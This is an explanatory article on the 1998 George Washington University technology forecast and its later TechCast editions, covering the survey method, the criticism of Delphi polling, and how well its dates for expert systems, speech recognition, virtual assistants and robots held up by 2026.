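# The 1998 George Washington University Forecast of Emerging Technologies and its dates for AI

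## How the George Washington University panel produced its dates

The George Washington University Forecast of Emerging Technologies, or GWU Forecast, was a survey that asked experts what year new technologies would come into use. William Halal, a professor of management at the university, began it around 1990 and repeated it through the decade. Halal, Kull and Leffmann reported on four rounds of the survey in *The George Washington University forecast of emerging technologies* (1998, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, volume 59, pages 89 to 110). The article covers 85 technologies, from fuel-cell cars and online shopping to robots and expert systems (programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists). The survey later moved to the web and grew into a forecasting service called TechCast.

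Halal's team wanted readers to see how the forecast changed over time. The article's subtitle calls it "a continuous assessment of the technology revolution", and in 2000 Halal described the project as "not simply an occasional study, but an ongoing effort". The team compared the rounds to see how far each date had moved. They also grouped the technologies into three successive decades to write scenarios in which one wave of innovation followed another. Business planners were an obvious audience. FleetOwner's *All in a day's work*, an article for trucking companies, presented the dates for hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles to help managers decide what to prepare for.

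### From the literature scan to a single year

The work began with environmental scanning, which means reading widely for signs of technologies that have not yet reached the market. Halal (2006), describing the later online version in *Technology's Promise*, lists the scientific literature, the media and the internet among the sources searched. By 1998 the scan had yielded 85 entries, which Halal and colleagues grouped into twelve fields. Their abstract names eleven of them. Computer hardware and software are separate fields, robots share a field with manufacturing, and the others include farming, energy, communications, transport and space.

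A name such as "electronic commerce" is not enough to date a technology's arrival, so an entry also needs a sentence defining what counts as arrival. Some of these definitions were much more precise than others. In FleetOwner's paraphrase of the 2000 edition, electronic commerce arrives when half of all goods sold in the United States are sold electronically, which a statistician could check. Expert systems arrive when their use to aid decisions in management, engineering and other fields is "routine". Two panelists could agree on how many firms would be using expert systems in a given year and still disagree about whether that use was routine.

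Halal and colleagues mailed the questionnaire to panelists and moved it online after the 1998 article. For each advance, they asked panelists to estimate the year it would occur, its probability, the size of its market and the nation that would lead in it.

The probability let panelists express doubt about whether an advance would happen at all. A panelist might think that fusion power would come in 2030 if it came at all, and put the chance of its coming at 40 per cent. The abstract's phrase "its associated probability" could have this meaning, or it could mean the panelist's confidence in the year. Halal's description of the online version uses the second meaning and calls the figure "Experts' Confidence". The market estimate let readers distinguish a minor convenience from an advance that might remake an industry. The question about the leading nation seems to have been dropped later,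 since Halal's 2006 account includes only the year, the confidence and the market.

The team then combined the answers into one forecast year per entry. The abstract does not make clear whether that year was a mean or a median, and the difference can be large. Suppose five panelists answer 2005, 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2040. The median, the middle answer, is 2010, but the mean is 2015 because of the one late answer. If a panelist answers "never", the mean cannot be calculated, but the median still can as long as most of the panel names a year. In KMWorld's *The Future of the Future*, TechCast's organisers report standard deviations averaging 4.3 years, which hints that the team used the mean, since a standard deviation measures spread around a mean. But that figure covers the whole run of the project up to the online period, so it is weak evidence for how the team combined answers from paper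 forms in the 1990s.

The size and membership of the 1998 panel are also unclear. FleetOwner describes its members as scientists, scholars and other experts from around the world, and the abstract gives no number. After the survey went online, Halal said he hoped "to draw on the knowledge of hundreds of qualified experts", which suggests that the mailed version had reached far fewer. By 2006 the online panel had 100 members. Halal put the number of responses behind its results at about 50 or more, well above the dozen experts he considers enough for a reliable survey of this kind. These later figures cannot safely be applied to the 1998 panel.

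### Was it a Delphi survey?

Halal and colleagues called their questionnaire "Delphi-type". In a Delphi survey, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. RAND's researchers reasoned that experts are more likely than other people to be right about their own field, particularly when they agree, but that in a meeting senior or talkative members sway the rest. So they kept the experts apart and had a coordinator pass information between them. In one early exercise, RAND asked experts about automation, space, population, war and weapons as far as fifty years ahead, and sent each respondent a summary of the previous answers before the next questionnaire.

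*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) lists three features that proponents of the Delphi method considered essential: the panelists are anonymous, the group's answer is a statistic, and the organisers poll repeatedly with feedback between rounds. The GWU Forecast did give the group's answer as a statistic. Its panelists were probably close to anonymous, since people filling in forms at their own desks do not know who else is doing so. It is less clear whether they received feedback.

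In a conventional Delphi survey, the repeated questionnaires belong to one study, and only the last set of answers counts as the result. The four GWU rounds took place over eight years, and each produced its own forecast. The panel's membership also changed, as Halal acknowledged in 2006. A forecast year could therefore have moved between rounds because the same people changed their minds after seeing what colleagues thought, because different people answered, or because the technology itself sped up or stalled. The abstract does not mention sending a summary back to the panelists.

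The online version comes much closer to the definition. Halal writes that the system feeds results back to the experts and that the process repeats every year or so. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Research Council report that examined TechCast from outside, found that participants could comment on one another's predictions. *Forecasting the Technology Revolution* (Halal, 2013) calls TechCast "an online Delphi system", without the earlier qualification. *Scenarios and the Delphi Method* (Zartha, Halal and colleagues, 2020) gives a looser definition, in which organisers repeat a questionnaire at least twice with experts who remain anonymous to each other. Even the mailed survey might meet that definition. It seems safer to regard the 1998 dates as the product of an expert poll, repeated every two years or so, in which the experts may have revised their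 answers after feedback, though this is unproven.

A poll without feedback may work as well as one with feedback. Panelists who never see the group's answer cannot learn from it, but their errors are more likely to cancel out because they do not shift their estimates towards it.

### The case against the method, and the case for it

That drift was one of Sackman's main complaints. In his report, which RAND itself published, he drew on about 150 Delphi studies and argued that the method yields "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". A panelist who learns that most colleagues said 2010 has a reason to move towards 2010 even if no one has offered an argument for it. Sackman also found that organisers had no systematic way of choosing experts, that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's, that vague questions produced ambiguous results, and that the format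 encouraged snap judgments on complicated matters. Above all, hardly anyone had checked the forecasts against what later happened. Sackman recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it by experiment, though he conceded that he had only suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

Some of these criticisms apply to the GWU Forecast. The charge of group pressure assumes that panelists received feedback, so it may not apply to the mailed rounds at all. The charge of vagueness does apply to entries such as the one about "routine" use of expert systems, though the online version partly addressed this by usually defining arrival as 30 per cent adoption. Snap judgment is also a fair concern, because a panelist who completed the whole form answered four questions on each of 85 entries, or 340 in all, on subjects from crops to spacecraft.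 Halal later asked experts to concentrate on what they knew best, which seems a sensible correction.

The choice of experts remained a weak point for longer. Thirty-six years after Sackman's report, the National Research Council's committee liked TechCast's simplicity and its international panel, about half of whom came from outside the United States. But it could not tell what the criteria for joining were, and some panelists had nominated themselves. The committee also noted that the administrators did not disclose how they screened topics.

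Delphi forecasts have sometimes done well. *Delphi technique* (McKiernan, 2007) cites a study by Basu and Schroeder in which a Delphi forecast of a new product's sales over its first two years came within 4 to 5 per cent of the real figure. Quantitative methods missed by 10 to 15 per cent and unstructured forecasts by about 20. The result is impressive, but the problem was easier than the one given to a panel asked in the mid-1990s about the robots of the 2010s, because the product already existed, the forecast covered only two years, and sales can be counted.

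TechCast's organisers argue in KMWorld that experts' biases fall on both sides and cancel out when their forecasts are combined, and that repeated surveys let the group learn. As evidence, they report that forecasts made over 15 years by a changing panel varied by about three years either way, and that several technologies had arrived within roughly the same margin.

The first of those findings is about stability, meaning how little a forecast year changes from one survey round to the next. A panel can repeat the same wrong year in every round, so stability is not evidence of accuracy. Stability also varied between technologies, and an average of three years can hide much larger changes. According to FleetOwner, between the 1998 and 2000 editions the date for electronic commerce moved from 2018 to 2004 and the date for fuel-cell cars from 2016 to 2010.

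The second finding does bear on accuracy, but its sample favours the forecast because it includes only technologies that had arrived and leaves out those that were overdue. In the mid-2000s, most of the forecast years were also still in the future.

### AI and robots when the panel answered

For a panelist filling in the form in the early 1990s, expert systems were the part of AI most visibly in use in the workplace. *Artificial Intelligence*, a National Academies chapter written in the late 1980s for readers outside the field, describes an expert system as having a base of knowledge, a method of reasoning with it, and an interface for the user. The knowledge is often written as if-then rules. A rule for a garage might be that if the engine turns over but does not start, there is fuel in the tank, and the plugs give no spark, then the ignition coil is suspect.

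The program can chain such rules forward or backward. Working forward, it applies every rule whose conditions match the facts the mechanic has typed in, then treats each conclusion as a new fact that may trigger more rules. Working backward, it starts with a possible fault, such as a bad coil, and looks for the conditions that would confirm it, asking the mechanic about the spark if that fact has not been entered. The rules were hard to get. Some of what specialists know is in textbooks, but they rarely discuss much of the rest, so someone had to draw it out of them and write it down. The National Academies listed automatic acquisition of knowledge as an open research problem.

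By mid-1987, about 1,500 expert systems were in use and several thousand more were in development. Probably more than half of those in use diagnosed faults in equipment such as cars or steam turbines. Others helped bank officers judge loan applicants or rescheduled work in a microchip plant when a machine broke down. The National Academies expected such programs to become the power tools of professional work.

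Other branches of AI had achieved less. Speech recognition could exceed roughly 95 per cent accuracy on a vocabulary of several thousand words, but only after the speaker had trained it by reading the whole list aloud, and speakers usually had to pause between words. Machine vision was useful for reading printed characters, analysing medical images and some factory inspection. Factory robots repeated fixed motions, and robots that could see and adapt were still a research goal. Neural networks, from which today's leading AI systems developed, were small experiments, and nobody had a theory of how large ones might learn reliably.

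That was the position shortly before the first survey round, and the field changed over the next eight years. The most famous result of the decade came in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a machine built only to play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

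## The dates for AI and robots, and how they were later revised

According to FleetOwner, the 1998 panel expected expert systems to be in "routine" use by 2010, helping managers, engineers and others make decisions. Companies already had such systems in the 1980s, so the panel was estimating how fast a working technology would spread.

This seems to be the only 1998 date for AI or robots available outside the article itself, whose full text is hard to find online. Open sources do not give the panel's probability or leading nation for expert systems, or any 1998 dates for programs that learn, neural networks, machine translation, speech recognition, software agents, mobile robots and automated factories. The questionnaire probably included several of these, since it had one field for computer software and another for manufacturing and robotics, but the abstract by Halal and colleagues does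 not list individual entries. The dates from the three earlier survey rounds are also missing, so it is unclear whether the forecast date for expert systems had been slipping throughout the 1990s.

The 2000 edition moved the forecast year for expert systems from 2010 to 2012, so they were still twelve years away, as they had been in 1998. The change may also have moved them from one of the team's three decade scenarios to the next. The abstract does not give the scenarios' boundaries, but if the first ended in 2010, expert systems fell in its last year in the 1998 forecast and in the second wave of innovation in the 2000 edition.

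### The later dates

Later dates are easier to find because Halal kept publishing them in magazines and talks. *The Intelligent Internet* (Halal, 2004) discusses speech recognition and computers that learn. Halal gave a date for robots in a 2006 article and returned to robots in an undated article on technology strategy, written in 2010 or later. His 2016 conference slides, *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, gave dates for AI. Only some of these dates came from the expert panel.

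| Published | Technology | Expected date | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Routine use of expert systems | 2010 | Panel | FleetOwner |
| 2000 | Routine use of expert systems | 2012 | Panel | FleetOwner |
| 2004 | Reliable speech recognition in common use | By 2010 | Halal's reading of trends | Halal |
| 2004 | Computers that learn and adapt | Within a decade | Halal's reading of trends | Halal |
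| 2006 | Smart robots in mainstream use | About 2020, possibly earlier | Panel | Halal |
| 2006 | 30% of highway traffic on automated roads | 2025, ±5 years | Panel | Halal |
| 2010 or later | Smart robots in homes and offices; AI automating routine tasks | About 2020 | Halal's summary of TechCast forecasts | Halal |
| 2016 | Weak AI replacing routine knowledge work | About 2025, ±6 years | Panel | Halal |
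| 2016 | General AI comparable to humans | About 2040 | Background data | Halal |

According to a note attached to the 2004 article, Halal's team had formed a company, TechCast, about two years earlier to pay for the project by selling subscriptions. Halal and the other officers owned it jointly with George Washington University and George Mason University. The National Research Council says TechCast launched in 1998, which fits the project's move online better than the company's founding.

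The panel also varied with the subject. For the e-commerce forecasts behind the 2004 article, Halal had 38 experts, about 22 of whom typically answered each question. In his May 2016 slides, he gave the panel's size as 130.

In the summer of 2000, Halal published a list of the ten leading technologies for the next decade. It included "smart, mobile robots" and virtual assistants (computers that learn a person's routines and carry out daily tasks). He chose the ten for their economic and social impact as well as for confidence that they would happen, so being listed was not the same as having a forecast date. Still, a reader would reasonably have expected smart robots by about 2010. By 2006, the panel's date for their mainstream use was 2020. A companion list for the next hundred years concentrated on transport, optical computing, biogenetics and space colonies, not AI.

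In these years Halal was more hopeful about AI than the panel had been, judging by its surviving dates. Halal (2003) wrote in *Artificial intelligence is almost here* that AI had not been very successful in the past but might "finally arrive in the next few years". A year later he expected a modest version of the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* by about 2010. He thought people would talk to life-sized virtual figures on wall monitors while they shopped, worked or saw a doctor.

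Halal cited products and plans as evidence. Amtrak, the American passenger railway, had replaced its telephone menus with a speech-recognition agent called Julie. General Motors had two million subscribers to a driver-assistance service that relied mainly on voice commands, and the US Defense Department's research agency was working on a computer that could assess its own performance and adapt. He also quoted the head of a company that made virtual robots, who had an obvious interest in predicting that the internet would be full of them by 2010. The panel supplied only the 2004 article's dates for 20 uses of e-commerce, and none of the article's AI dates came from a vote.

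The 2006 article gave a more cautious estimate for robots, putting the panel's date at 2020, and noted that Japanese and Korean firms intended to start placing robots in homes by 2010. In a scenario for 2020, Halal described computers as powerful as the human brain and AI throughout people's surroundings. His later article kept 2020 for robots and added that AI would by then be automating routine tasks, much as satellite navigation had solved the problem of finding a route.

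### Was 2040 the panel's date for human-level AI?

The 2040 date for AI comparable to humans is probably the one most likely to be quoted today, but the panel does not appear to have produced it. On Halal's slide about AI, it is the last item in a list headed "Highlights from Background Data", which also includes sales figures, products such as Siri and IBM's Watson, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would have the power of the brain by 2020. The panel's own estimate is on a separate line below the list, labelled "TechCast Forecast". The panel expected weak AI, which is software that performs particular tasks without general intelligence, to replace routine knowledge work in about 2025, give or take six years, in a market that would eventually reach about $700 billion.

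TechCast's staff collected background data, including other people's forecasts, for the experts to read before they answered, so the 2040 date may have come from outside the project. Confusion about the source began almost immediately, when Cooper's report on the talk, *Future May Depend on Learning to Develop a Global Conscience*, attributed both the 2040 date and the $1,000 computer to Halal. Halal may well have endorsed them aloud, but that would make them one man's opinion rather than the result of a survey of 130 people.

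The slide leaves unclear how much routine work AI had to replace for the 2025 forecast to come true. In *Forecasts of AI and Future Jobs in 2030*, Halal, Kolber and Davies (2016) give the threshold as 30 per cent and attribute the change to both robotics and AI. Even so, they concluded from a survey of TechCast's experts that the most likely outcome was a period of turmoil with relatively few net job losses. Another TechCast forecast in the same article was that unemployment in rich countries would rise to 10 per cent by 2021, give or take three years. The experts were 61 per cent confident in it.

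In the 2016 slides, Halal also listed "Singularity Arrives" among 22 wild cards, events that would matter a great deal if they happened. The singularity usually means the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and go on improving faster than people can follow. Its listed probability was 51 per cent, the second highest of the 22, and its social impact was +2, the same as for human cloning. The slide doesn't define the singularity or give a year for it, so no later event could show this estimate to be wrong.

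### Electronic commerce

The largest known revision in the GWU Forecast moved the date for electronic commerce 14 years earlier, from 2018 to 2004. This entry is more useful than the AI entries for judging the panel because its outcome is a quantity that people count. FleetOwner gives the definition (half of all goods sold in the United States) only for the later date, so a change in wording between editions could explain part of the revision.

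Halal's own figures show that the 2004 date was badly wrong. He put online retailing at 10 per cent adoption as of 2003, and online trade between businesses at 12 per cent. Both would have had to grow at least fourfold in about a year to meet the forecast.

Even the 10 per cent looks too high if it means a share of sales. eMarketer's *The Future of Retail 2019* (2018) put e-commerce at 10.9 per cent of American retail spending in 2019, excluding travel, event tickets and restaurant meals. If both figures measured the same thing, online shopping would hardly have grown in sixteen years, so Halal was probably measuring adoption more loosely.

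For retail sales, the 2004 date was more than 15 years too early. The 1998 date of 2018 was also too early, but it was 14 years closer. The panel abandoned it at the height of the dot-com boom, when experts were reading the same excited news as everyone else.

The 2018 date was wrong for retail sales, but it might have been roughly right for the whole economy if "all goods sold" includes sales between businesses. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, reported that the US Census Bureau put e-commerce revenue in 2018 at $8.3 trillion, of which $7.2 trillion came from goods. These totals cover all sectors and include sales between businesses, such as a factory ordering parts through an electronic system. With those sales counted, online trade was much closer to half by 2018 than the retail figure suggests. Calculating the share would require a matching total for all goods sold by any means,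 which the Census e-commerce figure does not provide.

TechCast later set an easier target for e-commerce, 30 per cent adoption. In 2004 Halal expected the main forms of e-commerce, including online retailing, to reach that level between 2004 and 2010. In the article he wrote in 2010 or later, he reported that most e-commerce was still at 10 to 15 per cent and expected it to reach 30 per cent "soon".

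### Three years either way

TechCast claimed in KMWorld that its results were "replicable within +/- 3 years", which gives an impression that is hard to reconcile with a 14-year revision. The claim is about stability, however, and even a much more stable forecast can be badly wrong.

Suppose four survey rounds predict that an invention will arrive in 2010, 2011, 2009 and 2010. The forecast is very stable, because every date is within a year of 2010. But if the invention arrives in 2025, all four dates are wrong by 14 to 16 years.

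Averaging many answers makes this kind of stability easy to achieve. Suppose that TechCast's standard deviation of 4.3 years is the spread of individual experts' answers, and 50 experts respond independently. The random error in their average is then 4.3 divided by the square root of 50, or about 0.6 years. A second panel of 50 drawn from the same field would usually land within a year or two of the first. Now suppose that the whole field is ten years too optimistic. The expected squared error of the average has two parts:

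bias² + spread² ÷ number of experts = 10² + 4.3² ÷ 50 = 100 + 0.37

The typical error is the square root of 100.37, or 10.02 years. Adding experts reduces only the 0.37. TechCast's argument that biases cancel out when the organisers combine answers is correct for personal biases, since one expert's pessimism offsets another's optimism. It fails when the experts share a bias, as they may have about online shopping in 2000.

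TechCast's record of arrivals leaves out overdue technologies, which makes its forecast errors look smaller, and checking early makes them look smaller still. If someone checked in 2006, the technologies listed as arrived that were forecast for 2003 could be at most three years late, because any that took longer would not have arrived yet. A technology forecast for 2012 could be on the list only if it came early. A fair test would include every forecast whose year had passed, count the overdue ones as misses, and wait long enough to learn how late they were.

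TechCast's claims nonetheless grew firmer over time. Halal (2008), in *Online learning systems*, suggested that formal studies could still measure the method's benefits and drawbacks. By December 2016, Halal and colleagues were calling the work "validated for accuracy", with an average error of about +1/−3 years for forecasts made ten years ahead. They cited Halal's 2013 article on the project. In its abstract, Halal describes the latest forecasts, an economic upturn expected around 2015 and the role of forecasting in reducing uncertainty, but does not mention a test of accuracy. It is also unclear whether −3 means that technologies arrived three years before the forecast year or three years after it, so a planner would not know whether to move the forecast dates earlier or later.

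The May 2016 slides give the same average error alongside the AI forecast, which has a band of six years either way (2019 to 2031 for weak AI). Anyone who applied the project's average error to that forecast would have expected far more precision than the panel offered. AI may have been harder to date than most technologies.

Halal also claimed that the process cuts uncertainty from 100 per cent to about 30 per cent. On the slides, background research removes 30 to 40 points and the expert survey removes about the same number. He defined the starting point as 100, and in the KMWorld article he based the reduction on experience. He stated no way of measuring uncertainty, so nobody else can check the figure.

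### The National Research Council's assessment

Halal wrote that the US National Academies had cited TechCast as "one of the three best systems in the world". He appears to mean the National Research Council's 2010 report on forecasting disruptive technologies. The report's committee compared three systems with its own ideal, but did not rank the world's systems. All three covered several fields and consulted multiple experts, and the committee had access to them and could meet their senior staff. The committee included X2, run by the Institute for the Future, because the study's sponsor asked for it. It added TechCast and Delta Scan, a British government project, so that it could examine different approaches.

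The committee did like that TechCast was cheap to run and easy to use, and that its experts took part readily. Each new answer updated the forecast immediately, whereas Delta Scan had last been updated in 2006. TechCast also gave numerical estimates of timing, market size and confidence for about 70 technologies. The committee thought any of the three systems could serve as the basis for a stronger one.

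The committee's ratings were more reserved. It found that TechCast "partially" met the ideal on five of six characteristics, including its data sources, forecasting methods and team, and that its tools for processing data were "limited". It was unclear how topics were selected or how experts qualified for the panel, and the committee described the experts as prescreened in one place and self-selected in another. The committee noted that the panel's make-up strongly influenced the results. The site worked only in English, offered no regional analysis, had no apparent procedure for reducing bias and produced only one view of the future.

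Accuracy was not one of the six characteristics, so the report cannot be used to confirm the three-year claim. The committee did note that TechCast published no signposts, earlier events that would show whether a forecast was on course. A subscriber who read in 2006 that smart robots would be mainstream by about 2020 had no list of events to check for in 2010 or 2015.

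## What had arrived by 2026, compared with the dates

By December 2026, every date recovered for AI and robots had passed except 2040, although the error bands on two of the forecasts run to 2030 and 2031. The forecasts' accuracy depends heavily on what counts as arrival, so the scoring rule has to come first.

### A rule for scoring

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, provides a rule for judging forecast dates. Mullins's team took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 old documents and established what had happened to 435 of them. When an event had occurred, they calculated the error by subtracting the forecast year from the year of arrival, so an event forecast for 1990 that came in 1987 has an error of −3. They counted a forecast as a success if the error was no more than 30 per cent of the time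 between making the forecast and the forecast year, or if the event fell inside a range that the forecaster had given. The 1998 forecast for expert systems was for 2010, twelve years ahead, so it succeeds if they arrived within 3.6 years of that date, between about 2006 and 2013.

The team also defined vague words. "On the market" means that people can buy it. "Should" counts as a prediction but "may" does not, so Halal's remark in 2003 that AI "may finally arrive" does not count. Existing is different from being commonplace. By 2010, for example, somebody had built a flying car, but few people had one.

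AI and robots need separate dates for demonstration, sale and common use, because developers often show a machine doing a task years before anyone can buy it. For common use, TechCast's later threshold of 30 per cent is the natural choice, although the 1998 panelists may never have seen it. If an event had not happened by December 2026, only the minimum size of the forecast's error is known. For a deadline such as "within a decade", Mullins measures from the midpoint of the period. Measuring from the deadline is simpler, and gives a smaller error when the technology came late.

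### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

The best-known exercise of this kind assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technical experts judge the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that the judges worked independently and used a five-point scale. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good one that had come true, and a 3 to something that might still happen. The two worst grades were for forecasts that were wrong or baffling. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent did.

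The pass rate was about 80 per cent in computers and communication, and below about 50 per cent in each of the other fields. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, while two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation. Albright argues that computing power was already growing steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. That reasoning does not apply well to expert systems, because cheaper chips made the programs faster but people still had to get the rules from specialists.

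Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, judged 49 per cent of the same 100 forecasts correct and another 25 per cent close. Mullins, who counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened near its predicted date, passed 12 of 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book. These results are not far apart, given how loosely Kahn and Wiener worded some forecasts. Albright's judges disagreed most about the vague forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

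Mullins's figure for expert surveys is much lower, at 10 successes out of 61. Nearly all of those forecasts came from RAND's 1964 Delphi study, a forerunner of the GWU questionnaire. But about a quarter of them were for dates more than 35 years away, and all of those failed, so the figure is a poor guide to how often twelve-year forecasts should succeed.

### Expert systems

The score for this entry depends on what "routine" means in FleetOwner's paraphrase. If it means rule-based programs that businesses had accepted as ordinary tools, the forecast came true before most of the survey rounds. Butler Cox (1990), a computing consultancy, described decision-support systems as accepted practice and listed expert system shells among the developments of the 1980s. A shell is an expert system without the rules, which the customer adds. UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization,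 wrote that companies were selling expert systems and using them for commercial decisions in medicine, manufacturing and law. In a separate introduction for lay readers, UNIDO reported that expert systems had matched or beaten human experts in many fields. An arrival in 1990 gives a forecast error of −20 years.

An error that large suggests a misreading. When RAND's 1964 panel forecast a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, Mullins's researchers assumed they had probably misunderstood the forecast, because the bazooka dated from 1942. The GWU panelists, too, must have meant something by "routine" that the systems of 1990 had not achieved.

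They may have meant decision software in ordinary use across the professions. Medicine was slow to adopt it. As late as 2006, Halal called medicine "probably the least computerized industry in the world". American doctors took up electronic records quickly after 2009, when Congress agreed to pay them for using them. From 2011, a practice that wanted the money had to switch on checks for dangerous drug combinations and at least one decision-support rule, such as a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a test. These are if-then rules like those in expert systems.

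Hsiao and Hing found in *Use and Characteristics of Electronic Health Record Systems Among Office-based Physician Practices* (2014) that 48 per cent of office-based doctors had at least a basic records system in 2013, up from 11 per cent in 2006. About 2012 is therefore a reasonable date for common use, an error of +2 years against the 1998 forecast and zero against the 2000 edition. That date could easily be a few years out, because the figures cover one country and a doctor can have the software but ignore its warnings.

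The answer changes again if language models count. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Instead of writing rules for a language model, developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of numbers until it is good at predicting the next word, and then train it further to give useful answers. They don't have to interview mechanics, because what mechanics know is in the manuals and forum posts used for training. The training text also covers tax law and French grammar, so one program can advise on all of them.

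The drawback is that a language model's answers are hard to trace. When an expert system diagnoses a faulty ignition coil, the mechanic can look up which rules produced the diagnosis. A language model calculates its answer from all its numerical parameters together, and it may present an invented fault code as fluently as a real one.

By 2025 AI was in wide use in all three professions:

- **Doctors:** The American Medical Association (2025), in *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care*, reported that 66 per cent of American doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38 per cent in 2023. Only 12 per cent used it to help with diagnosis.
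- **Managers:** Gallup (2025), in *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, found that 33 per cent of American leaders, meaning people who manage other managers, used AI at least a few times a week.
- **Engineers:** In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, 51 per cent of professional programmers said they used AI tools every day. Programmers are only one kind of engineer, and probably the keenest on AI.

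The surveys suggest an arrival in 2025, an error of +15 years. Even that date is generous to the forecast, because the surveys also cover other kinds of AI, and much of the doctors' use was for paperwork, not decisions.

The 2012 date seems the fairest of the three because it fits the word "routine" and concerns the sort of software the panel knew. The 2025 date depends on a technology that hardly anyone in 1998 could have had in mind.

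### Speech, assistants and other software

The other early software forecasts were Halal's own judgment, not the result of a panel vote. In 2004 he expected reliable speech recognition to be common by 2010. He noted that Sprint already offered voice dialling on most of its mobile phones, so the forecast was already true for that simple task. For freer speech, the obvious product is Siri, which Apple put on the iPhone in October 2011, a year after his date. Pew Research Center (2017), in *Nearly half of Americans use digital voice assistants*, found that 46 per cent of American adults used voice assistants. Common use therefore came by 2017 at the latest, an error of no more than +7 years.

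Halal's modest version of the talking computer in the film *2001*, due about 2010, has a similar range of possible errors. Halal (2016), in *Forecasts and Strategy for a Changing World*, listed Siri among his examples of intelligent systems, and if Siri qualifies, the error is +1. But the film's computer can hold a conversation on almost any subject. The first widely available product that could do so aloud was probably ChatGPT, which OpenAI gave a voice in September 2023. By that standard, the error is +13. The life-sized virtual people on wall monitors were still rare in 2026.

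He was more accurate about computers that learn, which he expected by 2014. Google's Android phones began using neural networks trained on recorded speech in 2012, so his error was −2 years. He also had in mind a self-assessing military computer, but it is hard to say when, or whether, that arrived.

In his 2000 list, he predicted that virtual assistants would learn a person's routines and carry out daily tasks within ten years. Google Now, released in 2012, could work out a user's commute and warn of traffic without being asked, so the part about learning routines came true two years late. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in web forms and order groceries. If the prediction is judged by when assistants could carry out tasks, the error is +15 years.

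The panel did vote on the 2025 date for weak AI replacing routine knowledge work, but that forecast cannot be settled yet. Language models can do a good deal of this work, but the forecast comes true only if employers have handed about 30 per cent of it to machines, and nobody seems to have measured that share. The panel's range also runs until 2031.

### Robots

In 2006 the panel expected smart robots to reach 30 per cent adoption in about 2020, but the published forecast does not define the group adopting them, which could be households, factories or firms. Halal more helpfully described machines that walk, climb stairs, speak with people and perform complex tasks, and he expected them to become affordable helpers.

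Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale long before the panel's date. iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002, four years before Halal published the forecast, so the panel must have had a more capable robot in mind. Robot vacuum cleaners also have not clearly reached 30 per cent of households. iRobot has sold more than 50 million robots, but the world has roughly two billion households.

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made low, wheeled robots that carry warehouse shelves to workers. By mid-2025 Amazon had a million robots of various kinds. Most of them move goods around buildings that Amazon has arranged to suit them, which is useful but much easier than climbing stairs.

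If driverless taxis count as robots, they arrived in the year the panel forecast. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. However, Halal put cars in a separate field, transport, so the robot forecast probably did not include them. By 2026, driverless taxis were operating in a growing number of cities but still carried a tiny share of the world's passengers.

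The panel forecast that 30 per cent of highway traffic would run on automated roads by 2025, give or take five years. Halal described lanes with electronic equipment that would steer and brake each car and keep the cars in close convoys. Waymo and its rivals put the sensors and computers in the car instead. Convoy lanes were not in common use by December 2026, though the panel's range runs to 2030.

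Humanoid robots are the closest to what Halal described, and they were still in trials. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes-Benz was testing Apollo, a two-legged robot made by the American company Apptronik, at its Berlin-Marienfelde site, where the robot carried components and assisted workers.

The robot Apollo's success varied widely by task when it ran Gemini Robotics 2, an AI model that controls robots. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the scores that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported. Apollo scored 76 per cent at picking things up from a shelf but 46 per cent from the floor, and 92 per cent at unscrewing a light bulb but 36 per cent at screwing one in.

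A factory needs much more reliable work. A robot that handles one part a minute and succeeds 96 per cent of the time still fails two or three times an hour, so a person has to stay nearby to fix the failures.

The panel's date for robots of the kind Halal described was more than six years too early. That is outside both Mullins's margin, which ended in 2024, and the margin of three years either way that TechCast's organisers claimed in KMWorld for technologies that had arrived. In his 2000 list, Halal put smart, mobile robots within ten years, which was more than 16 years too early.

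### The scores

| Entry | Forecast year | What counts as arrival | Arrival | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems in routine use | 2010 (1998 edition); 2012 (2000 edition) | Rule-based programs accepted in business | By 1990 | −20 or earlier; −22 or earlier |
| | | Decision software common across professions | About 2012 | +2; 0 |
| | | AI, including language models, common across professions | About 2025 | +15; +13 |
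| Reliable speech recognition | 2010 | Voice dialling | By 2004 | −6 or earlier |
| | | Voice assistant on sale | 2011 | +1 |
| | | Voice assistants in common use | By 2017 | +7 at most |
| Modest talking computer | 2010 | Siri | 2011 | +1 |
| | | Spoken conversation on most subjects | 2023 | +13 |
| Computers that learn | 2014 | Trained neural networks in a mass-market product | 2012 | −2 |
| Virtual assistants | 2010 | Learns routines | 2012 | +2 |
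| | | Carries out tasks online | 2025 | +15 |
| Weak AI replacing routine knowledge work | 2025 ±6 | 30% of the work | Unknown | Cannot be scored yet |
| Smart robots | 2020 | Home vacuum cleaner on sale | 2002 | −18 |
| | | Warehouse robots common at one company | By 2025 | +5 at most |
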